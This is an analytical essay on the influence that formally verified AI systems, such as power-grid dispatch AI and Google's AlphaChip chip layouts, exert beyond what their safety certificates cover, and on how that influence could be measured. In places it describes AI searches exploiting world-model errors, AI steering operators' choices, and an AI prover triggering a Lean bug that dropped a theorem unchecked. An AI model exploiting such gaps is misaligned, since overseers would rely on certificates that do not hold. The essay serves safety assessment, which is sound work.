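Effects on power lines take the longest to appear. Suppose congestion costs consumers £60 million a year and a new line would cost £45 million a year, so the line is worth building. The AI then finds better ways to route power around the bottleneck, congestion costs fall to £35 million, and the company cancels the line. The decision is sensible on those figures, but they leave out the value of the second route the line would have given the grid in a storm. Ten years later, the grid still lacks that route, and every dispatch certificate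 is based on the network without it.

The certificates themselves may make such decisions more likely. Ammann wants verified results to "do real institutional work", such as helping a regulator accept a vendor's safety case. A regulator that trusts certificates has a better reason to approve a smaller reserve than one that has seen only a sales presentation. The certificate would then affect the grid through the regulator's decision, although the proof covers only the schedule.

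### AlphaChip in Google's processors

A chip layout can act through institutions in a longer series of steps. A better layout may improve an AI chip, giving AI companies more computing power to train more capable AI. The best-documented case is AlphaChip, whose layouts Google has used in its tensor processing units (TPUs), the chips on which it trains its AI models.

AlphaChip places a chip's large blocks, called macros, one at a time on an empty grid and receives a reward only when the layout is finished. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* explains that the system first practices on blocks from earlier TPUs, then produces layouts in hours instead of the weeks or months people would need.

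In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) list the number of AlphaChip layouts that went into Google's production designs: 10 in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p, 25 in Trillium and 7 in the Axion processor. The three, who all helped create AlphaChip, say it beat human experts by a wider margin in each TPU generation. Google also used it for Ironwood, its 2025 TPU, according to Marini (2025) in *3 things to know about Ironwood, our latest TPU*.

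Google tested AlphaChip against commercial tools and human experts in a blind study in May 2020. For each of 20 TPU blocks, the engineer responsible for the block ranked anonymous layouts by final quality, and seven other experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial tool 13 to 4, with 3 ties, and another 15 to 1, with 4 ties. It also produced the best layout more often than the human experts. License terms prevent Google from publishing a comparison that names the tools.

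### The dispute over AlphaChip's results

Outside researchers have had much less success with AlphaChip. An early test by a group at the University of California, San Diego found that older methods did as well or better. In a later review, the chip-design researcher Igor Markov accused AlphaChip's creators of cherry-picking and other bad practices. *Nature*, which had published the original AlphaChip paper in 2021, investigated the paper and upheld it in 2024 with an addendum.

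Goldie and co-authors objected that the San Diego test gave AlphaChip no practice on other chips, a twentieth as many programs to collect experience, and half as many graphics processors. They also objected that it stopped some training runs too early and used older manufacturing technologies. They pointed out that Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing tools, and had co-written one of the unpublished studies that his review relied on.

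The San Diego group responded with new experiments in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023, since revised with results up to November 2025). They started from the trained model that Google released in 2024, doubled the suggested number of training rounds, and added designs in 7-nanometer technology. Their main comparison was with simulated annealing, a decades-old method that tries random changes and gradually stops accepting ones that make the layout worse.

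Simulated annealing produced shorter wiring than AlphaChip in seven of nine test cases, while AlphaChip did better on total timing delays in most. Human experts beat AlphaChip in five of the six cases with larger designs. On one of those designs, AlphaChip used about 21,500 processor-hours, simulated annealing about 900, and a commercial tool from Cadence fewer than three. The Cadence tool also produced shorter wiring than AlphaChip in all nine cases.

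Goldie and co-authors consider it unfair to compare AlphaChip with secret commercial software that was released years later and might have borrowed from it. To check whether the release year mattered, Cheng and colleagues ran Cadence's 2019, 2020 and 2021 versions on one design and got similar results. Cheng and colleagues know of no published reproduction of the 2021 claims by outsiders. Google says a second internal team reproduced them before releasing the code.

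Google's long use of AlphaChip is good evidence that the layouts are good enough to manufacture, since a bad TPU would hurt the company far more than an embarrassing paper would. It is weaker evidence of how much better they are than a current commercial tool's layouts. Anyone can inspect the outside tests, but they don't include Google's own TPU blocks, the designs AlphaChip has worked on most. Later researchers seem to regard AlphaChip as pioneering but limited. *DiversePlace* (2026) describes the early learning-based methods as slow and often weak at producing legal layouts or handling large designs.

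The dispute affects the size of the residual influence, which depends on the reference layout. If a commercial tool would have done just as well, AlphaChip's layouts have added almost nothing to AI capability, even though they are in chips that train powerful models.

### From a better layout to more capable AI

AlphaChip optimizes a quick score that stands in for chip quality, based on wire length, density and congestion. On one design, Cheng and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.40 between this score and the length of the finished wiring, but only 0.09 with total timing delays (1 would mean perfect agreement). Goldie and colleagues reply that machine learning often relies on weakly correlated stand-ins, such as the noisy task of predicting the next word, from which language models learn. That defends the method, but a better score doesn't guarantee a faster chip.

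Layout is also only one of many influences on a chip. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports that peak performance per TPU rose about 100-fold between 2017 and 2025. Even a layout gain of several percent would be hard to see in an increase that large. The paper describes denser logic, larger arithmetic units, faster memory and less precise number formats. Google also connected 36 times as many chips in each supercomputer, which brought the increase in peak performance per supercomputer to about 3,600-fold.

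An invented example gives a sense of scale. Suppose an AI's layouts reduce the power lost in wires by 5%, wires use 30% of the power in the affected blocks, and those blocks use a fifth of the chip's power. The whole chip then needs

$$0.05 \times 0.30 \times 0.20 = 0.3\%$$

less power. If electricity limits how many chips a company can run, the company gets about 0.3% more computing. That is still worth having at the scale of current data centers. The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two* (2026) reports that Anthropic's use of TPUs will grow to 3.5 gigawatts in 2027, and 0.3% of that is about 10 megawatts.

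More computing power then produces a smaller gain in capability. If a language model's prediction error falls with the 0.05th power of training computation, roughly as early studies found, 0.3% more computation reduces the error by about 0.015%. Improving one part of a system also improves the whole by less. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the AlphaEvolve system sped up an important matrix calculation by 23%, which reduced the training time of the company's Gemini models by only 1%.

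The speed of layout may matter more than its quality. A 100-fold improvement over eight years is about 5% a month, so a chip that arrives one month earlier could be worth more than all the power saved in the example. However, an AI accelerator takes two to three years to design, manufacture and deploy, and faster layout brings the chip forward only if layout is holding up the rest of the project.

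Newer systems do more of that project. AlphaEvolve proposed removing unnecessary bits from a TPU's arithmetic circuit, and Google included the change in an upcoming chip after checking that the circuit still worked correctly. This is one of the closest existing examples of a verified AI output helping to build more capable AI. The check covered what the circuit computes, not what people would train on the chip. By May 2026, AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool for designing the next TPUs, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026).

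In August 2026, Architect Labs announced that its AI had designed and verified an entire AI accelerator, Redwood, in under two weeks from a specification written by two people. Redwood currently runs on a reprogrammable chip, so the two weeks don't include manufacturing. According to the Chinese news report *一颗完全由AI设计的芯片，全球首款！* (华尔街见闻), AI models running on Redwood have already found ways to improve its timing and software. AlphaChip's creators, Goldie and Mirhoseini, have founded Ricursive Intelligence with a similar aim. The company says it wants AI and the hardware it runs on to improve each other.

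Whether the total gain from such a loop can grow without limit depends on how large each gain is relative to the one before. If a 1% improvement in one generation of chips helps AI find another 0.1% in the next, and each later gain is also a tenth of the previous one, the total approaches only 1.11%. If each gain leads to an equal or larger one, the total has no such limit. AlphaChip's record gives little reason to expect that from layout alone. Systems that design whole chips could lead to much larger further gains, and a layout's certificate wouldn't cover any of them. More capable AI could also reduce some risks, so it is uncertain whether this residual influence would be harmful or beneficial overall.

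### Many small influences

Ammann expects other people to build the programme's most consequential applications after it ends, using its open-source tools. The residual influences of those applications could add up, and the shared tools could give them the same blind spots.

Suppose a country runs 1,000 verified systems, and each changes the yearly chance of a major blackout by 0.001 percentage points. If each change is equally likely to be up or down, independently of the others, most of them cancel. The typical total is

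$$0.001 \times \sqrt{1{,}000} \approx 0.03$$

percentage points. If all the systems use the same AI model and it pushes them all in the harmful direction, the total is a full percentage point, about thirty times as much.

Rare failures are different. Suppose instead that each of the 1,000 systems has a 0.01% chance each year of causing serious harm through something its world model omits.

| Source of the failures | Chance of at least one failure in a year | Chance that all 1,000 fail |
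|---|---|---|
| Independent flaws | 9.5% | Practically zero |
| One flaw shared by all | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| A tenth of each system's risk comes from a shared flaw | 8.6% | 0.001% |

The expected number of failures is 0.1 a year in every row. A shared flaw makes a year without failures more likely, but it also makes a simultaneous failure possible, and a grid that can survive losing one system may not survive losing a thousand. However, engineers who find a shared flaw can fix it everywhere at once.

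Buying from different vendors reduces this risk only partly. The vendors may still use the same world model, and their customers may have the same regulator. If that regulator sees one company do well with less reserve and relaxes the reserve requirement for everyone, companies using different software will still see correlated effects.

### What short horizons leave out

Defenders can reply that repeated verification accounts for slow changes as they happen. If the company has cut its reserve too far, the verifier will reject every schedule, and the company will find out.

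This is a real protection, but it has a limit. Suppose the world model is sound, and each certificate $t$ allows a chance of harm of at most $\delta_t$. Over a long period,

$$P(\text{harm}) \le \sum_t \delta_t + P(\text{at some point, no schedule passes})$$

Short horizons help keep the first term small. With a limit of one in a million per day, it is about 0.37% over ten years. The second term depends on reserves, staff and power lines, and no dispatch certificate limits it. If earlier cuts create a 1% chance each year that no schedule will pass, the chance over the decade is almost 10%. A rejected schedule is a warning rather than a blackout, but it may come on a winter evening when a new power line is still eight years away.

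So with short horizons, some slow effects show up as rejected schedules and others go uncounted. A rejection doesn't show that the company cut its reserve partly because of earlier schedules. And if the specification covers only the loss of a single line or plant, schedules may keep passing while the grid becomes less able to survive two failures at once. Ammann lists transmission planning alongside dispatch as a possible application, so a second certificate could test investment plans over many years. It would need assumptions about demand, plant closures and regulators, which a five-minute certificate can leave out.

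Short horizons don't help with a finished chip, because it may stay in use for years. Jouppi and colleagues assume that a TPU is used for six years when they calculate its carbon footprint.

Another reply is that these effects follow any useful technology and are a matter for public policy. Better human forecasters could also persuade a company to hold less reserve, and a faster commercial layout tool could also speed up AI development. The reply works well under the standard that compares a new system only with the one it replaced, because most of the influence may cancel. Governments already regulate parts of both paths; for example, Google had to check that AlphaChip complied with export controls before releasing the code. But leaving an effect to public policy doesn't make it small, and anyone who certifies a limit on the total chance of harm still has to allow for it.

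The reply also depends on public institutions remaining able to respond. In a 2026 thesis, Ammann treats this as an open problem, asking whether institutions can absorb and govern the new technology without losing the channels through which people keep those institutions broadly aligned with human interests. Ammann looks for ways to keep decisions accountable, auditable and open to challenge, and to reduce harmful side effects rather than leave others to bear them. On a grid, those channels include dispatchers who can refuse a schedule and engineers who can tell a regulator that a proposed reserve is too small. If a company cuts those jobs because the AI has done well, fewer people will be able to explain to the regulator why the cut was a mistake.

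## What evidence could show how large the residual influence is

Nobody has measured how a verified output affects operators, markets or institutions, so both sides argue from analogies and invented figures. Several existing methods could replace some of those figures with data. The methods test different premises, and most work only for effects that appear within weeks or months.

### Comparing predictions with outcomes

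The easiest evidence to collect would come automatically from a certified grid's runtime monitor. The grid company only has to count how often the monitor finds a measurement outside the range the world model allows. This count mainly tests the premise about equipment. With 105,120 dispatches a year, an error rate of one in 10,000 would produce about ten recorded errors a year. The same record could also show quick market reactions, because demand would differ from its forecast in the same direction whenever the price rose.

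But the record can't show whether an output caused what happened. Suppose operators approve more line maintenance whenever a schedule shows full batteries. Engineers refit the world model to last year's data, and it now correctly predicts that lines tend to be out of service when the batteries are full. The model's errors shrink, but the schedules still lead operators to take lines out. In *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, Zou (2026) distinguishes in general terms between predicting what is likely to happen and working out what would happen if someone deliberately changed the conditions.

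A search can also select for the model's optimistic mistakes, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues note in *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), so the model may be accurate on average but make large errors on the schedules the AI chooses. Suppose an AI compares 100 schedules that would all cost the same in reality, and the model's cost estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of £1,000. The schedule that looks cheapest will seem about £2,500 cheaper than it is, even though the model is right on average.

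To test the premise about free choice, the company could occasionally run a schedule drawn at random from the acceptable ones and compare the model's error on it with the usual error on the AI's picks. A consistent gap would mean the search was exploiting the model's mistakes. The test covers only what sensors or meters record.

### Running the AI unseen, then live

Before the AI goes live, it can run alongside the existing controller without anyone seeing its schedules. It receives the same forecasts and bids, and the verifier checks its answers, but the equipment follows the old optimizer. A year of this would show how often the AI declines to answer and how many acceptable schedules it has to choose from. Accountants could also calculate what each plant would have earned under the AI's schedules. A 1% fall in the gas plant's income would be unlikely to close it, but a 40% fall would be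 a reason to contact the owner.

Nobody can react to a schedule they haven't seen, so this stage can't test the premises about people, markets or institutions. Each schedule also starts from a grid that the old optimizer has been running, so the AI never works from the results of its own earlier decisions.

Once the new controller goes live, people can react to its schedules. The company can then compare prediction errors before and after the changeover, but a mild winter or a new power line could also change those errors. Keeping the old controller running, with its schedules hidden from operators, would help because engineers could compare both controllers' schedules in the same weather. They still wouldn't know how operators would have behaved under the old controller.

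An experiment in a training simulator could measure something closer to residual influence as defined. The operators would see the AI's schedule and believe it was in force, while the simulated equipment followed the old one. Any difference in the maintenance they approved or the alarms they missed would then come from seeing the AI's schedule. The scenarios would have to be short, because operators would soon notice that the batteries weren't following it.

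### Measuring a search engine's influence

Computer scientists have already measured a similar influence on people. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, defined a quantity for how much a company can change its users' behavior by changing its algorithm. For a search engine it is

$$\mathrm{PP} = \sup_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q \in Q} E\,\big|z_{a_0}(q) - z_a(q)\big|$$

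where $Q$ is a set of searches, $a_0$ is the current arrangement of the page, and $\mathcal{A}$ contains the alternatives. The outcome $z$ is 1 if the user clicks on a particular result and 0 if not. In words, performative power is the largest average change in behavior that the company could cause by acting differently.

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured it with a browser extension called Powermeter, which 85 volunteers installed. At each search, the extension randomly left the page alone, swapped two of the top three results, hid ads or shopping boxes, or hid these and swapped the top two results. The change took about 40 milliseconds, too short for users to notice. The extension kept the same arrangement for each user and query, so reloading the page didn't reveal a different order. The researchers excluded data from each volunteer's first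 four days, in case people behaved differently while still thinking about the study.

The data include 45,625 usable clicks from five months, almost 99% of them on Google. The top result received 43% of clicks in its normal place and 24% after trading places with the second, a relative drop of about 44%. When it traded places with the third result, it lost more than half its clicks. On pages with shopping boxes, a one-place drop combined with the boxes and ads reduced its clicks by 66%.

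Performative power could be larger than these effects because the researchers tried only a few mild arrangements, and because individual changes in opposite directions cancel out in an average. However, the researchers recruited the volunteers personally, so other users might respond differently. They also assumed that one rearranged page doesn't affect a person's later searches. An earlier Bing experiment in the European Commission's investigation of Google ended after a week because users were sensitive to the worse results.

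Existing records can sometimes substitute for an experiment. Hardt and colleagues used an earlier study of search advertising to derive a lower bound of 0.0048 clicks per ad shown, about 21% of the click rate in the second slot. The study compared ads close to the cutoff between two slots. Electricity markets have similar near-ties, so researchers could test the premise about markets, without changing any dispatch, by comparing how plant owners bid after narrowly winning and after narrowly losing.

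### The same experiment in a control room

TenneT's GridOptions gives operators a list of ways to relieve congestion. TenneT could test a version that lists only options that have passed the verifier, in random order, and record how often operators choose the first one. It could also randomly show or hide the certificates to see whether operators check options less carefully when they can see the certificates. Every option would be certified either way, so the experiment would add little risk.

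Estimating the effect on the whole grid from this result also requires figures for the other steps in the causal chain. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues give an example in which 80% of a shopping site's referrals come from Google, and 70% of those come while the site is among the top two results. If an unfavorable arrangement removes about 53% of those clicks, Google can redirect $0.8 \times 0.7 \times 0.53$, or about 30%, of the site's traffic.

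Suppose the operators of an invented grid make 1,000 congestion decisions a year, take 60% of them from the list, and change 20% of those choices when the order changes. The AI could then redirect 120 decisions a year. If each redirected decision adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of a blackout, the added risk is 0.12% a year, about three times the 0.037% in the earlier certificate.

The multiplication assumes that operators are as easy to steer in an emergency as during routine work, which seems doubtful. It also assumes that the AI always orders the list in the most harmful way. Performative power measures what the AI could do, so it is a better guide to selected influence than to accidental influence.

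### Switching controllers at random

Some reactions involve the whole control room, so the company would have to switch controllers for longer periods. *New tab page recommendations cause a strong suppression of exploratory web browsing* (2018) reports a small experiment of this kind. For blocks of five days, a browser extension changed the page volunteers saw when they opened a new tab. Because people joined at different times, the blocks didn't line up with weekends. A grid company could similarly choose at random, before each eight-hour shift, whether the AI or the old optimizer would run it.

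Suppose operators open the detailed security screen for 40% of the old optimizer's schedules, and the company wants an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 36%. The standard formula requires about 2,300 independent schedules from each controller. Schedules within a shift aren't independent. With 96 in each shift and a correlation of 0.05 between them, the requirement grows by a factor of

$$1 + (96 - 1) \times 0.05 = 5.75$$

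to about 138 shifts per controller. One control room could finish in three months.

Blackouts are far too rare to measure this way. If the AI doubled the risk from one in a million a day to two in a million, the company would need roughly 64,000 years with each controller to have the same chance of detecting the increase. Trials therefore have to count something more common, such as missed alarms, and someone then has to estimate how often missed alarms lead to blackouts.

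Random switching is the best available test of short-run reactions by people and markets, but it detects only effects that stop when the AI stops. An operator who loses the habit of checking will also check less during the old optimizer's shifts, which makes the two controllers look more alike than they are. The gas plant's owner decides whether to close the plant based on a whole year's income, and a closure would affect the old optimizer's days too. Random trials may also miss selected influence if the AI behaves differently on only a few critical evenings.

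Switching by region allows longer trials, but power flows between regions, so a change in one region can affect prices in another. If the AI's schedules lower the price by £3 in its own region and £2 next door, comparing the two regions shows a difference of only £1.

To test the premise about institutions, researchers would have to compare whole grid companies for years. They could record how much reserve each company holds and how many dispatchers can still run the grid by hand. But there are few companies to compare. If six take part and three are chosen at random to receive the AI, there are only 20 ways to choose them. Even if all three companies with the AI cut their reserves more than the other three, chance alone would produce that pattern one time in 20.

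### How strong an omitted path would have to be

Where nobody can run a trial, sensitivity analysis can show how strong an omitted factor would have to be to overturn a conclusion. Suppose a study finds that grid companies with a dispatch AI had no more interruptions than the others. Those companies may also have spent more on power lines, which could have hidden a harmful effect. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making Sense of Sensitivity*, give the size of the resulting error as

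$$|\text{bias}| = \text{SE} \times \sqrt{\text{df} \times \frac{R_Y^2\,R_D^2}{1 - R_D^2}}$$

where SE is the estimate's standard error and df is its degrees of freedom, which grow with the amount of data. $R_D^2$ and $R_Y^2$ are the shares of the remaining variation in AI adoption and in interruptions that the omitted factor explains. With a standard error of 0.5 minutes per customer a year, 100 degrees of freedom, and both shares at 10%, the error is about 0.53 minutes. The finding of no effect could then conceal half a minute of extra interruptions, on top of ordinary sampling error.

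Cinelli and Hazlett suggest comparing an omitted factor with factors the study measured to judge whether it could plausibly be strong enough to eliminate the estimated effect. In their main example, on attitudes to peace in Darfur, it would have to explain about 14% of the remaining variation in both exposure to violence and attitudes to peace.

*Plausibly Exogenous* (Conley, Hansen and Rossi, 2012) deals with the exclusion restriction, and so more directly with complete mediation. The method allows a range for the strength of any path that bypasses the mediator, instead of assuming there is none. Suppose letters to doctors lead to 10 more vaccinations and 2 fewer hospital visits per 100 patients. If the letters work only through vaccination, each vaccination prevents 0.2 visits. If the letters might also change visits by up to 0.5 per 100 patients in either direction by another path, each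 vaccination prevents between 0.15 and 0.25 visits.

On a grid, engineers want to measure the influence that bypasses the world model, so they would subtract the modeled effect from the total. Suppose a randomized trial shows that frequency spends 1.2 more minutes a day outside its normal band when the AI is in control. The AI also keeps 50 MW less reserve, and the world model attributes 0.02 minutes to each missing megawatt. That explains 1.0 minute and leaves 0.2 for unmodeled paths. But if the true figure per megawatt could be anywhere from 0.016 to 0.026, the remainder lies between −0.1 and 0.4 minutes. A trial can therefore show a clear total effect and still leave the residual influence uncertain, because the world model's estimate isn't accurate enough.

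An engineer can also work backward from a limit. Suppose "negligible" means less than a tenth of the certified 0.037% a year, operators face two serious alarms a year, and a missed alarm causes a blackout one time in 1,000. The AI would exceed the limit if it raised the share of missed alarms by

$$\frac{0.000037}{2 \times 0.001} \approx 0.019$$

or about 1.9 percentage points. To detect a rise of that size from a starting level of 5%, researchers would need about 2,500 simulated emergencies with the AI and as many without it. At twelve per operator, that is around 425 operators, if their responses are independent. Several grid companies would probably have to cooperate, but it is within reach. The existing studies, with one participant for ACAT and eight for GridOptions, are far too small.

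### Bugs in verified software

Software has the longest record of failures in systems that were proved correct. Fonseca and colleagues examined three such systems, each of which coordinates several computers, in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). They found 16 bugs, but none in the proved protocols. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the systems to the network and the operating system, three were in specifications, and two were in verification tools.

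In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang and colleagues tested compilers on randomly generated programs and reported more than 325 bugs. In CompCert, a compiler whose steps are mostly proved correct, they found errors only in the unproved parts. After its developers fixed those, about six years of processor time spent on testing found no more cases of wrong code. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) reports that most of CompCert's bugs have been in the last step, which prints the assembly instructions. It estimates that CompCert has many orders of magnitude fewer bugs than ordinary compilers.

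Both audits support the defenders' view of what verification achieves inside the proved part, as does the example of seL4, a small operating-system kernel. According to *A survey on formal specification and verification of separation kernels* (2015), seL4's developers found 160 bugs in the C code, 144 during verification and 16 in testing.

AI now writes many more proofs, and the gaps have moved toward the specification. Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove that test programs for 123 software libraries never crash. In *Pre-QED*, Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026) point out that each test program uses its library in one particular way. They built a small library whose test program passes verification. The program opens an input of any length, reads up to 64 bytes from it once and closes it. The proof is correct, but the library is still unsafe, because a user who reads 40 bytes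 twice from a 64-byte input, as the rules allow, makes the library read 16 bytes past the end.

Verifiers contain bugs too, which matters when an untrusted AI supplies the certificates. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes proofs by DeepSeek-Prover, an AI, that triggered a bug in which Lean silently dropped the theorem without checking it. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports errors in commercial tools that check a chip's circuit against the C program it should implement. Companies rely on these tools for sign-off, and some of the errors could have let a wrong circuit pass.

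A verified checker seems much more robust than an unverified one. *Keel* (2026) compares two programs, one verified and one not, that check proofs about code inside the Linux kernel. Researchers fed both about 64 million deliberately altered certificates. The verified checker never crashed, hung or leaked memory. The same test exposed five numbered bugs in the unverified one, and a 180-byte certificate could trigger a kernel fault.

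These counts can't be turned into a base rate for verified dispatch because they have no usable denominator. We can't tell from sixteen bugs in three systems how often users were harmed, and a longer search might have found more bugs. The audited distributed systems were also research projects, with fewer users to find faults than a national grid would have.

Auditors can read the code around a proved program or run it a million times from the same starting point, but they can't do that with a trader or a regulator. None of the audits counted programmers who became careless because their compiler had been proved correct. The audits are therefore useful evidence about equipment, specifications and verifiers, but they have almost no bearing on the premises about people, markets and institutions.

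### What trouble-free years can prove

A grid company might prefer to point to its own record. If each dispatch has an independent chance $p$ of causing harm, the chance of $n$ harmless dispatches in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value that makes this equal to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

To support a claim that the chance of harm is less than one in a million per dispatch, the company needs three million harmless dispatches, which would take one control room about 28.5 years. A single harmful dispatch would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million dispatches, or 45 years.

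Even that claim is weak, because a one-in-a-million risk per dispatch still allows about a 10% chance of harm each year. Supporting the certificate's figure of one in a million per day would take three million days of observation, or more than 8,000 years. A hundred control rooms could reach that total in 82 years, but only if their failures were independent, which they might not be if the rooms all run the same AI.

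The calculation also assumes that the risk stays constant. If the company replaces its AI every six months and restarts the count, each version's record can support an upper bound of only about one failure in 17,500 dispatches, or six a year. Slow effects can also raise the risk over time. A decade without blackouts may persuade the company to cut its reserve, so the risk could be highest when the record looks best.

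Trouble-free operation has the advantage of testing all the premises together, but it can support only loose bounds on the residual influence. It also can't separate the effects of that influence from those of storms and faulty equipment.

### What grid trials have measured

SAGEflex, the grid project in ARIA's programme, has not published any measurements of how operators or markets respond to its systems. *GradMAP* (Zhou, Zeng and Morstyn, 2026) describes a simulation from the project in which 1,000 small neural networks each control a battery, heat pump or generator in one home on a standard model of a local grid. When training ignored the grid's limits, voltage on one test day exceeded the upper limit by up to 3.6% of the normal voltage. Training with the limits reduced the worst violation to just under 1% and raised the day's cost from $4,452 to $4,724.

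That is a large improvement, but a verifier with the same voltage limit would reject the result. The simulation also takes prices from a real British tariff as fixed data, so the thousand devices can't affect the prices they respond to. Zhou and colleagues say their focus is not market design. If they made the price depend on total demand, they could use the same software to study when the feedback between price and load becomes unstable, though the answer would depend on the price formula they chose.

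The project's other result listed by PSAL Oxford is also about equipment, in this case data centers that adjust their power use to help steady grid frequency. But Thomas Morstyn, who leads SAGEflex, told the University of Oxford (2025) that the project aimed to give system operators confidence in adopting the technology. If it succeeds, the operators' confidence will be one of the paths of influence that need measuring.

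A more realistic trial took place outside ARIA's programme. For five days in December 2025, Emerald AI's software controlled 96 graphics processors at a London data center through more than 200 simulated grid events (Electrical Review, *UK-first AI grid trial cuts London data centre power demand*, 2026). *Power-Flexible AI Factories* (Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius, 2026) reports that the system responded in less than a minute and cut its power use by up to 40%. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (2026) reports similar flexibility on a 130 kW cluster. Cutting such a cluster's power use by 40% saves 52 kW, far too little to move a market price. These trials support the premise about equipment but don't test the others.

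### Results that should change minds

Both sides could agree before a trial on which results would count against them. For a grid, reasonable candidates would be:

| Premise | Should reassure critics | Should worry defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice | Prediction errors are no larger for the AI's schedules than for randomly drawn ones | Errors are consistently larger for the AI's schedules, or its refusals cluster on tight evenings |
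| Equipment | A deliberate search for omitted behavior finds only errors that the margins cover | Many plants disconnect together in a way the model rules out |
| People | Operators catch planted errors as often with certificates as without | Certificates make operators miss two more serious alarms in every hundred |
| Markets | The response to prices stays below the assumed limit even in shortages | The response exceeds the limit, or batteries on the same software switch together |
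| Institutions | After ten years, companies with the AI are as well prepared for its failure as those without | Companies cite their certificates when they ask to cut reserves or staff |

One large enough effect in the right-hand column would refute the claim that residual influence is negligible, while defenders of the claim need good results in every row. The row on institutions will take the longest to test, so defenders may have to limit their claim to the first few years.

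Chip companies could get answers sooner by giving engineers layouts in which two masked blocks sit too close together, and showing a randomly chosen half of them a clean sign-off report. They could also manufacture test chips from AI and human layouts and measure how much information each leaks. If both groups of engineers caught the flaw equally often, and chips from AI layouts leaked no more than those from human layouts, critics would have little left to object to except what buyers do with the chips.
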